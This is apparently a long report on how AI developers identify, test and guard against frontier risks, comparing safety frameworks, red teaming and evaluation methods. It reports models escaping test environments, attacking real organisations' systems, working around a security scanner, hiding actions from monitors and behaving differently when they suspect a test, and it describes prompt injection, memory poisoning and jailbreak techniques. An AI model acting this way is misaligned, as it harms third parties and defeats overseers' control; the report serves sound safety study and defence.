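Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), staff set Critical Capability Levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. The levels cover misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation. They also cover a model's ability to do AI research, because this could reduce society's ability to manage AI's other risks. In April 2026 Google added lower Tracked Capability Levels to capture significant risks in some of these areas before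 they become severe.

Because capabilities can grow between assessments, Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels. A model that reaches one gets a closer analysis and a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but staff may raise the alert threshold instead if they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable. Raising the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy. It also gives a team under pressure a way to clear an alert without adding safeguards, so the written reasons for each change matter.

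Google can still release a model that crosses a critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and it acknowledges that such judgements often involve "some level of subjective analysis". For misuse, it considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, and what other public models can already do. Before launching Gemini 3, Google assessed it against an earlier version of the framework.

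Harmful manipulation shows how much wording matters. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes Google's full definition, which covers only models that someone could misuse to manipulate people in high-stakes situations. Google told Axios that it had developed new evaluations for this, some with human participants. OpenAI defines the risk as strategic distortion of human behaviour, and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Microsoft tracks a model's ability to distort behaviour or beliefs at scale, but has not yet set thresholds for it.

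A chatbot that slowly makes a lonely teenager dependent on it doesn't fit these definitions well, because there may be no malicious user or campaign. That case is left mainly to product rules such as the Sensitive Interactions Policy.

The next table compares three other frameworks: Microsoft's (February 2026 version), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025 version).

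| Company | How it sets the threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Rates weapons, cyber and autonomy risks as low, medium, high or critical. A model rates high if, for example, it meaningfully helps someone with a general science education to develop and deliver a known weapon | Safeguards must bring the rating down to low or medium before release |
| OpenAI | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented new ones | Safeguards before release at high, and during development as well at critical |
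| Meta | High: the model gives significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological outcome. Critical: it would uniquely enable one | No release at high; a halt to development at critical |

Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. Anthropic used to make a similar promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stricter safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. The argument has some force, since a pause by Anthropic does not make a rival's dangerous model safer. But the original promise was valuable because it would hold when competitors continued, which is when a company is most tempted to continue too.

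Competitors' releases affect the other frameworks too. Google and Microsoft both consider how much a model adds to what existing tools can do, and OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Withholding a capability does little good if people can already download it elsewhere. But if every company judges its own risk against the others' releases, the least careful company can loosen the standard for all of them.

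### How the rules change

Companies often revise their frontier frameworks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that four versions appeared between May 2024 and April 2026, and that only the latest came without a press release. Some of these changes are healthy, since the science of testing for frontier risks is young. Google DeepMind (2025) said that its September 2025 revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance.

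Adding risks to a framework does not necessarily tighten its rules. Microsoft added harmful manipulation and loss of control to its framework in February 2026, after new laws in Europe, California and New York, but said that the year's changes did "not reflect shifts in operational policy". It is still researching how to test for both risks and how much of either to accept. Its revisions are fairly easy to follow because it attaches a log of changes and promises to publish any material revision within 30 days of adopting it.

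Google's most disputed revision came in February 2025, when it removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The list was part of the 2018 version, which Google wrote after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage.

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis explained the new principles in a blog post, pointing to global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead its development. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning limits it had set for itself, and that its freedom to do so showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Margaret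 Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, feared that the company would now work on technology that can kill people.

Manyika and Hassabis have a serious case, because a democratic state that needs AI for its defence may be worse off if the most capable developers refuse to help. The new principles still commit Google to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. But the change made the rule harder to apply. Google now describes the core of its principles as pursuing AI where the likely overall benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". An engineer asked to work on a weapon could once point to a sentence in the old list that ruled it out, but now has to argue about how much national security is worth in lives, with managers who know more about the contract and have the final say.

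## Identifying risks during research, design and internal use

A rule against leaking private information helps staff only if they know how their system might do so. They have to work this out early, when they may have only a plan or a half-trained model to examine. They record what the company is building, check it against a list of known risks, imagine how each harm could happen, and decide which to deal with first.

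### Inventories and risk taxonomies

An inventory is a record of a company's models, services and products and how they fit together. If researchers discover that a model reveals personal details from its training data, the company needs to know that day which products use the model. Microsoft already had inventories of its models and services. Its new Standard gives every team the same definitions of a model, a platform service and an application, so that all teams count the same things.

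A risk taxonomy is a categorised list of known risks. Microsoft keeps a central taxonomy of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychosocial risks, and teams use it in their required risk assessments. It has aligned the taxonomy with its AI Security & Safety Bug Bar, which defines common AI vulnerabilities and content problems and their severity. Designers planning for a risk and engineers later investigating a complaint about it can then use the same name for it.

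A catalogue mostly contains harms that somebody has already seen or thought of, so teams also use threat modelling. They describe a particular system and work through how people could attack or misuse it and how it could fail by accident.

### A worked example: an agent that answers email

Suppose a company plans an agent that reads a user's email, sends replies and remembers useful facts, such as suppliers' details. This example is invented.

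1. **Describe the system.** The team marks every place where text reaches the agent and every action the agent can take. Anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of it.
2. **List the assets.** The mailbox holds contracts, medical letters and links for resetting passwords. The user's good name is an asset too, because people will treat the agent's replies as the user's word. So is the agent's memory, since later replies depend on it.
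3. **List who could cause harm.** An outside fraudster could attack the agent, a colleague could exploit a shared mailbox, and the user could send scams. The agent could also do damage by misunderstanding a request, with nobody to blame.
4. **Trace the routes to harm, rank them and give each an owner.** The table shows the result.

| Route | What could happen | Likelihood | Severity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
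| Prompt injection | Hidden instructions in a stranger's email make the agent send back private messages | High | High | Security lead |
| Excess permissions | The agent can open all the firm's files and attaches a salary list to a routine reply | Medium | High | Product manager |
| Corrupted memory | An email plants a false bank account number, and the agent gives it to a customer a month later | Low | High | Engineer responsible for memory |
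| Misuse by the user | The user sends thousands of tailored scams | Medium | Medium | Abuse team |
| Runaway exchange | The agent and a supplier's agent answer each other all night | High | Low | Email engineer |

A rough calculation can support the ratings. If 10,000 trial users each receive 40 emails a day, the agent reads 400,000 emails daily. If one email in 100,000 contains hidden instructions, the agent receives four attacks a day. If it obeys one attack in 20, it leaks something about 73 times a year. Both rates are guesses until they are tested, but even if the estimate is ten times too high, there would be about seven leaks a year, so prompt injection remains the top-rated risk.

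Some teams turn the ratings into numbers and multiply them, which can be misleading. On a scale of one to three, corrupted memory and the runaway exchange both score three, although the first could cost a customer their savings and the second only fills two inboxes with messages. Severity should count for more when nobody can undo the harm.

The exercise can also expose a weak safeguard before anyone builds it. The team might propose letting the agent reply only to the email's sender, but in a prompt injection attack the sender is the attacker. Restricting the agent to reading the current conversation would help more, because the attacker has probably already seen most of it. But the agent then couldn't answer questions like "What did we agree last May?", and the user may have wanted it for exactly those questions.

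Each risk needs an owner who can change its cause. For example, the product manager owns the risk that an AI agent has excess permissions because she decides which files it may open, whereas the security lead can only object to her decision. Some risks concern more than one person. An email that corrupts the agent's memory concerns both the security lead and the memory engineer, so they need to agree who acts.

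### Microsoft's threat modelling and early guidance for agents

Threat modelling is harder for agents than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps, and its behaviour can change as it remembers more. Microsoft has developed a version for agents that looks for four risks in particular:

- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example by emailing a contract to a stranger.
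- **Permission escalation:** the agent gains access that nobody meant it to have.
- **Memory poisoning:** someone plants false information that the agent later relies on.
- **Cross-agent interference:** one agent disrupts or misleads another.

Microsoft added the method to its Responsible AI Standard and to its Security Development Lifecycle, its process for building secure software. More than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on the method, but the number of designs they changed afterwards would be better evidence that it works.

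Threat modelling can reveal a risk for which the company has no rule yet. In such cases, Microsoft's Emerging Technologies programme gives early advice based on the company's AI principles. Microsoft can later turn this advice into requirements in the Standard.

Microsoft seems to have handled memory in roughly this way. It first issued separate guidance, then refined its policies with the help of a workshop with outside participants, and its Sensitive Interactions Policy now covers memory. Early advice lets engineers adjust a design while changes are easy to make, but a team that follows it may have to rebuild its product if the eventual rule is stricter.

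### From Google's research to its policies

Google's researchers also study risks from systems that are not yet products. Their work on manipulation is the clearest case of such research becoming policy. They identified mechanisms by which generative AI can manipulate people, and ways to evaluate those mechanisms. Google then used this work to write the harmful manipulation threshold in its Frontier Safety Framework.

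In March 2025, Google published a method for generating "constitutions", or rules that guide a robot's behaviour. It also worked with Princeton University on ways to predict robot failures without testing physical hardware. With such predictions, a team could learn that a robot tends to drop kettles before giving it a full one.

Research on agents influences company rules less directly. In a September 2025 paper, researchers considered what could happen when agents trade with one another too fast for people to supervise, and proposed identifiers for agents and closed test environments. In December 2025, researchers examined how a network of specialised agents might reach AGI even if no single agent did. They recommended circuit breakers and oversight of the agents' collective behaviour. Google can test its own agents in closed environments, but circuit breakers for a whole market would need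 other companies or governments to take part.

In April 2025, Google's researchers also published a plan for developing AGI safely. The plan assumed that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030, and it covered risks from people who use AI for cyberattacks and from AI systems that deceive their users. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test without a human attacker directing them.

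### Why reviews now start before release

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. It would therefore never have gone through a launch review.

*OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, under *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass one safety review before employees use the model and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may also check these earlier decisions, and the board committee oversees them.

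OpenAI gives three reasons for strict controls during research. The models have not completed the safety training and reviews required for release. Experiments can also be larger than anything a customer would run. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Finally, training involves a huge number of actions that no person checks individually.

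OpenAI describes use by employees as a major change in risk. At this point a model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and its internal infrastructure. If it misbehaves, it could damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its other models, which is more serious than an email agent with too many permissions leaking a salary list. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI therefore tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions.

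In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped test environments. According to EconoTimes, the state wants a court to order safeguards.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause of the year on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyber capability. At that threshold, OpenAI's rules require safeguards even during development.

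For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from scores on the tasks it attempts. The company then restarted some of the work but kept its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

The other pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI fixed the error and had teams of agents attack its defences. They found further flaws, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

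During this pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more demanding rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to predict.

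Some outsiders doubted the reason for the August pause. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, relays a suggestion that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that was going badly, and that outsiders could hardly tell the difference. The Hugging Face incident is well supported, since the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own reports on it. The evidence for the scope of the pause and the work OpenAI did during it comes mainly from OpenAI.

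### The cost to research speed

Early review takes computing power as well as time. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model's activity adds about 20% to the computing power that activity uses, although the figure varies between tasks. A team with a fixed number of chips, all used for such activity, would have to run about one-sixth fewer experiments to make room for the monitoring.

Delays can affect revenue. Sam Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon but that the pause would affect later ones. The company has since held back GPT-6.1 Astra and acknowledges that its stricter demands for evidence slow releases. Some investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's revenue growth when it accepted the August delay, as 刘 notes, so the pause is somewhat less likely to have been purely cosmetic.

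*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends doing risk management before the final training run, to keep the burden small. For example, the designers of an email agent could restrict its access to files in an afternoon, but doing so after launch would mean removing a feature that customers rely on.

Many experiments never become products, so a full review of each would waste specialists' time. It is better to choose models for thorough review by what they can do and which systems they could reach if their controls failed than by whether the company intends to release them. The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument against limiting thorough reviews to models intended for release.

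### Risks that teams cannot foresee

A careful team will still miss some risks. OpenAI paused staff use of another new model after several incidents. In one, the model worked around a security scanner through steps that each looked acceptable, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time could have approved them all. The company built new tests from these incidents before letting a limited group of employees use the model again. OpenAI concluded that tests before deployment remain essential but that further behaviour emerges during deployment, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

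There is a good case for a period of staff use, because the users are few and know what normal behaviour looks like. Staff use also exposes the company's own systems to any problems the tests missed.

Outside reviewers can find some gaps earlier. In a 2026 pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

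A shared vocabulary may also help. OpenAI's staff noticed the agents' messages in May, and they might have investigated sooner if they had had a category such as Microsoft's "cross-agent interference" to apply.

Other unexpected risks come from how people use the agent. Someone in a custody dispute might let the email agent answer a former partner because reading the messages is too painful, and the agent could agree to change the children's weekend schedule. The team's table doesn't cover this case because it involves no attacker, false memory or unnecessary permission.

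## Testing models and products before launch

Once a team has listed a system's risks, it has to measure how often each one occurs, using repeatable tests called evaluations. It also has to look for risks it missed, which red teaming can reveal by having people or automated tools try to make the system fail. At Microsoft, product teams run baseline evaluations on their own products. Central teams run additional tests on high-impact systems, such as the more capable general-purpose models and anything that counts as a sensitive use.

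### How to build an evaluation

Suppose the team behind the email agent wants to know how well it resists prompt injection. The details are again invented.

1. **Define the risk.** Two people reading the same result should reach the same verdict. The team decides that the agent fails if instructions in an incoming email lead it to send anyone information that the user did not ask it to share.
2. **Write the test cases.** Staff write 50 attack emails by hand and use a language model to turn them into 500, with instructions hidden in attachments, signatures and foreign-language text. They add 500 harmless emails with ordinary requests, such as forwarding an invoice to the accounts department. An agent that ignored every request would survive all the attacks and be useless.
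3. **Run the system.** The team tests the whole agent on made-up mailboxes, with the settings and safeguards that customers will get.
4. **Grade the outputs.** A simple program can check whether private text left the mailbox. Someone, or another AI model, has to judge the less obvious cases, such as a reply that hints at a colleague's illness.
5. **Compare the result with a threshold.** Before the test, the team decided that at most 1% of attacks may succeed. The agent obeys four of the 500, or 0.8%.

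The agent seems to have passed, but an agent with a true failure rate as high as 1.8% would still do this well about one time in 20. With 500 attacks, the team could be confident of a rate below 1% only if the agent obeyed no more than one of them. The threshold may also be too generous. At the four attacks a day assumed earlier, a 1% failure rate means about 15 leaks a year.

A poor definition in the first step can invalidate everything that follows. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a Microsoft paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical test that counts a reply as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply the rule consistently, but the results would be worthless. Real definitions have less obvious flaws. Many studies count any refusal as safe, which would include a chatbot's refusal to talk to a suicidal teenager.

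Microsoft has automated much of this work. An internal framework divides a risk into narrower categories, generates test questions for each, labels the replies and calculates the scores, while policy and subject experts supervise. In June 2026 the company released ASSERT, an open-source tool that uses a similar method to test whether AI systems follow written rules. For example, a developer might write a rule that an agent must get approval before paying for anything. ASSERT turns the rule into a list of behaviours the developer can inspect, generates test cases, runs them and scores the agent against the rule. It keeps versions of the tests and scoring methods, so an auditor can repeat an evaluation later.

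Tools like this cannot correct a bad rule, such as Meta's permission for chatbots to flirt with children.

Some judgements still need many human reviewers. For Copilot Health, Microsoft combined automated tests with reviews by members of the public and more than 250 licensed clinicians from over two dozen countries. The reviewers assessed the product's clarity, tone, helpfulness and safety.

### Red teaming at Google and Microsoft

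A red teamer can follow a hunch and try a sequence of requests that no one would have put in a test set. If the email agent refuses to forward a contract but offers to summarise it, the tester might ask for a very long summary, then for one in the contract's own words. Red teaming produces examples of failures but gives little indication of how often customers will encounter them. An evaluation measures a failure rate that the company can track across versions, but only for failures that somebody has defined.

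Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents. Automated tools extend the team's work. For the agent in the Chrome browser, for instance, security researchers write a varied set of attacks, and language models then produce variations on them.

A separate Novel AI Testing team evaluates systems for which established tests may not exist, including advanced agents and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's own data. Personalised replies are hard to test because the same words can be harmless to one person and harmful to another. For example, Gemini shouldn't suggest unwinding with a glass of wine to a user whose emails show that he is recovering from alcoholism.

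Google tests agents in a closed imitation of the web that reproduces long online interactions and current attacks. In February 2026, Google was still adding "Buddy Agents", which log everything the tested agent does and check in real time whether it follows the rules.

Microsoft formed its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team focuses on new, high-impact technologies. It carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about 50% more than the year before. The team looks for problems, which the product teams must then fix.

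Like Microsoft's count of pre-release reviews, these totals measure activity. An exercise at Google and an operation at Microsoft may differ greatly in size, and a hundred operations that find nothing could mean that the products are robust or that the testers lacked imagination. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed industry cases and research. They considered red teaming potentially valuable but argued that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A company could answer much of the criticism by publishing what its testers tried, what they found and what it changed as a result.

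### Lessons from red teaming 100 products

In Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account of the company's earlier red teaming, covering more than 80 operations up to October 2024. They advise testers to start with a possible harm and work back to the ways of causing it. The harm depends on what the model can do and where people use it. For example, a small model that cannot read coded text does not need tests with coded instructions. Any model carries more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories.

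Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones. One model that accepted text and images usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when testers wrote the request on an image. Academic research has focused heavily on attacks calculated from a model's internal workings, but few real attackers have access to those workings, and most do not need it.

Testers also have to examine the ordinary software around the model, because evaluating the model alone would miss flaws there. One video application used an outdated component to process video files. An attacker could have uploaded a specially made file and reached Microsoft's internal resources.

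Many harms involve no attacker. According to the paper, harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when someone has worked hard to extract it. The red team therefore also plays ordinary users, including people who are grieving or thinking of harming themselves. Microsoft was working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to develop guidelines for these conversations.

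Red teamers can measure a suspected problem by repeating a test many times. To look for gender bias in an image generator, one red team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their sex, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures can show a pattern that a single picture of a female secretary could not. Microsoft's RAMPART tool, released in May 2026, helps developers turn red-team findings and past incidents into tests that run automatically whenever they change an agent.

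The red team does not expect testing ever to make a system completely secure. It tests and repairs systems repeatedly, aiming to make attacks cost more than they are worth. The paper describes the team's own work through cases the team selected, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much red teaming reduces harm.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a team examines 2,000 randomly chosen chatbot outputs and finds no severe failures. If the true failure rate were 0.15%, a sample with no failures would occur only about 5% of the time (0.9985 to the power of 2,000), so 0.15% is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Dividing three by the number of outputs gives approximately this bound, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

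Even a bound of 0.15% can allow many failures when a product has many users. The table is based on a million outputs a day.

| Outputs tested without a severe failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Severe failures a day consistent with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.15% | Up to 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | Up to 1 |

The true number could be zero in every row, but the smaller tests cannot rule out hundreds of severe failures a day.

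Testing where failures are likely is much more efficient than testing a random sample. Suppose severe failures occur only in conversations about self-harm, which account for one output in 1,000. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would include about two from such conversations. If the team instead tests 2,000 outputs from these conversations and finds no failure, the 0.15% bound applies to the 1,000 that occur each day, so at most one or two of them would be failures. The same amount of testing gives a bound a thousand times tighter. But the bound does not cover severe failures in other conversations, such as those about medication, if the team was wrong to rule them out.

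All these figures depend on the sample resembling real use. Before launch there is no real use to sample, so teams rely on records from earlier products, invented conversations or a small trial. A chatbot tested on adults' questions in English may be used by Hindi-speaking teenagers in its first week. The calculation also requires outputs to be independent, and 2,000 replies to minor variations of 20 questions provide far less evidence than 2,000 replies to different questions.

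The assumption is least accurate for attackers, who can keep trying until something works. If a forbidden request succeeds 1% of the time, Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that 392 attempts give an attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. A low failure rate therefore offers little protection from a persistent attacker unless the company detects and limits repeated attempts.

### Errors of AI graders

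Few companies could pay people to read three million replies, so developers use AI graders, which are models that label other models' outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that graders work well on simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content. Graders are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, where their red team has needed human specialists.

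Graders miss some harmful replies and wrongly flag some harmless ones. If they miss a fifth of severe failures and find none in a sample of 2,000 replies, the upper bound on the severe failure rate rises from 0.15% to about 0.19%. Comparisons between systems can be even less accurate, because a grader may make different mistakes on each.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give harmful replies to half of all requests. The grader is right 80% of the time on both, but it labels 46% of one system's replies as harmful and 60% of the other's. The table shows what these figures imply for 1,000 replies from each system.

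| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that are really harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful replies that the grader flags | 380 | 450 |
| Harmless replies that it flags by mistake | 80 | 150 |
| Measured rate of harmful replies | 46% | 60% |

Reviewers who saw only the last row would think system A was clearly safer. This kind of error occurs in practice. Two graders often mistook the distinctive safe responses of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, for harmful behaviour, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Other research has found that graders can favour outputs from their own model.

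The remedy is for people to check some of the grader's work separately for each system, reading replies it passed as well as ones it flagged. Staff who read only the flagged replies will find its false alarms but not the problems it missed.

### Attack success rates that cannot be compared

Red teams increasingly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Companies and researchers use it to claim that a new model is safer than the last or that one attack is stronger than another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many such comparisons are unsound even without grader errors.

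Comparing the success rates of two attacks can mislead when one gets more attempts than the other. A well-known study reported that its new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older attack on 31%. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed, while the older attack had a single attempt.

To see how much repeated attempts matter, the Microsoft researchers tested Llama 2, an older Meta model, without any specialised attacks. They gave it 160 supposedly harmful requests 50 times each, on a setting that made its answers more random. It gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 specialised attacks on the same model, the best had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but repetition alone evidently accounts for much of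 the success that had seemed to come from clever attack design.

The test requests can also be unsuitable. One of those 160 asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the companies' policies would forbid. Of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, the researchers judged that one clearly did, seven were borderline and two clearly did not. Answering the last two would be useful, but the study counted answers to them as failures.

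Google reports that Gemini 3 is more resistant to prompt injection. Such a claim is informative if the old and new models faced the same attacks, with the same number of attempts, and the grader was equally accurate on both. A team in a hurry to launch could improve its score without changing the model by giving the attackers fewer attempts.

The criticism does not apply to red teaming that only looks for failures. If a tester gets the email agent to send out a medical letter, the company has a fault to fix, whatever the attack's success rate.

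### Models that behave differently in tests

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Abdelnabi and Salem studied this at Microsoft in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025), using three openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On a standard set of harmful requests, between 7% and 23% of the models' responses contained reasoning about whether the request was a test.

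To test whether such reasoning changed what the models did, the researchers collected passages in which a model suspected a test and passages in which it just worked on the task. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it distinguished the two kinds of passage with 93–95% accuracy. This identified a pattern of activity that they could strengthen or suppress by editing the model.

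Each model received 150 pairs of harmful tasks. In one pair, the model had to forge a transcript from Stanford University in one task and from an obviously fictional "Test University" in the other. The table shows the share of tasks each model carried out.

| Model | Fictional institution | Real institution | Real institution, test pattern suppressed | Real institution, test pattern strengthened |
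|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 70% | 36% | 29% | 56% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21% | 12% | 9% | 28% |

All three models carried out more of the harmful tasks when the institution was plainly made up. A company that tests only with fictional names could therefore overestimate how dangerous its model is.

When the researchers suppressed the test pattern in Qwen3, the model carried out twice as many harmful tasks involving real institutions. Some of its good behaviour seems to have depended on treating the request as a possible test, so an ordinary evaluation could make it look safer than it would be in use. Suppression made the other two models slightly safer. If the effect can go either way depending on the model, testers cannot apply one standard correction to their results.

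One weakness of the experiment is that editing a model may change more than its reasoning about tests. The researchers also counted a task as done if the model put anything into the document tool, so the figures may include watered-down results. In one example, Qwen3 wrote a fake celebrity endorsement but labelled it fictional. The models are small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that a change of name can alter them so much.

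A team can check for the problem with little extra work by running each test in both an obviously artificial version and a realistic one. If the results differ widely, the team has reason to distrust both until it understands why. More realistic tests help, but they can also be more dangerous to run.

### Tests that reached real systems

Companies test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve secret text. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that would block hacking, to find out what the model could do without them. An error in the test environment can then allow a capable model to attack other people's computers.

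In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. But a configuration error had left Claude connected to the real internet.

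In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because the company had the same name as the fictional target and the model assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, but when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually carried on.

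Anthropic at first treated the incidents mainly as a "failure of operational security", as quoted by TechSpot. By September it also blamed the models. It had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 episode with stronger clues that the internet was real, and the model continued until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer outputs without the preceding events were much more likely to judge them real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

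The reruns support that conclusion, although the testers share the blame for giving the model a false assurance. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never set a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality, but it has now built one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so the results cannot show what they would do to a real company.

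The incidents suggest several changes to how companies run such tests:

- **Check the isolation from outside the model.** Before each run, staff can try to reach an outside address from the test environment. A separate network block should stop the connection and raise an alarm. A sentence in the instructions does neither.
- **Define the targets and allow the model to stop.** The instructions should list the systems that the model may attack. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
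- **Watch while the test is running.** The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which gave staff plenty of time to intervene if they had known. Anthropic discovered the Opus 4.6 incident, which took place in January, only in August.
- **Monitor actions as well as reasoning.** One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. Network records would have shown the connections regardless of what the model wrote.
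- **Hold partners to the same rules.** Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

Looking for past incidents takes much more work than preventing them. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a set of other tests that also had internet access. Its second covered roughly 481 million records, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The second search found no further cases as serious as the four already identified. This result is fairly reassuring, although it relies on one Claude model to recognise misconduct by another.

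Isolation is not an option when a test needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions in that case. For such tests, whoever runs the test must decide beforehand which sites the model may contact, block the rest, and have someone ready to end the run.

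## Building safeguards into models and products

When a test reveals a failure, the team has to prevent it or limit the damage. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm. Some safeguards change the model itself, while others control its inputs, its outputs and the actions it may take. Every safeguard has a drawback, usually that it makes the product more expensive, slower or less useful.

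### Safeguards inside the model

Developers can remove harmful material from the training data. A model trained without realistic pictures of mutilated bodies will be worse at drawing them. But filtering cannot prevent every harmful picture, because models can combine things they learned separately, such as a celebrity's face and a nude body. Filtering can also remove too much. A model trained without pictures of wounds would be little use to someone illustrating a first-aid manual. Mistakes are expensive to correct because the company may have to train the model again.

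After this initial training, Google trains its models to follow its content policies through reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good example answers. The model can then refuse to help build a bomb even when the request contains no suspicious words. Refusal is likely but not certain, and unusual wording can still get past the training. Training can also make a model too cautious, so that it refuses to tell a parent which houseplants are poisonous.

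### Safeguards around the model

System instructions are text that the company adds to a conversation to guide the model. Google adds some only under certain conditions. Staff can rewrite an instruction in minutes, which helps when a problem needs an urgent fix. But the model may give the instruction too little weight, especially if a user argues with it.

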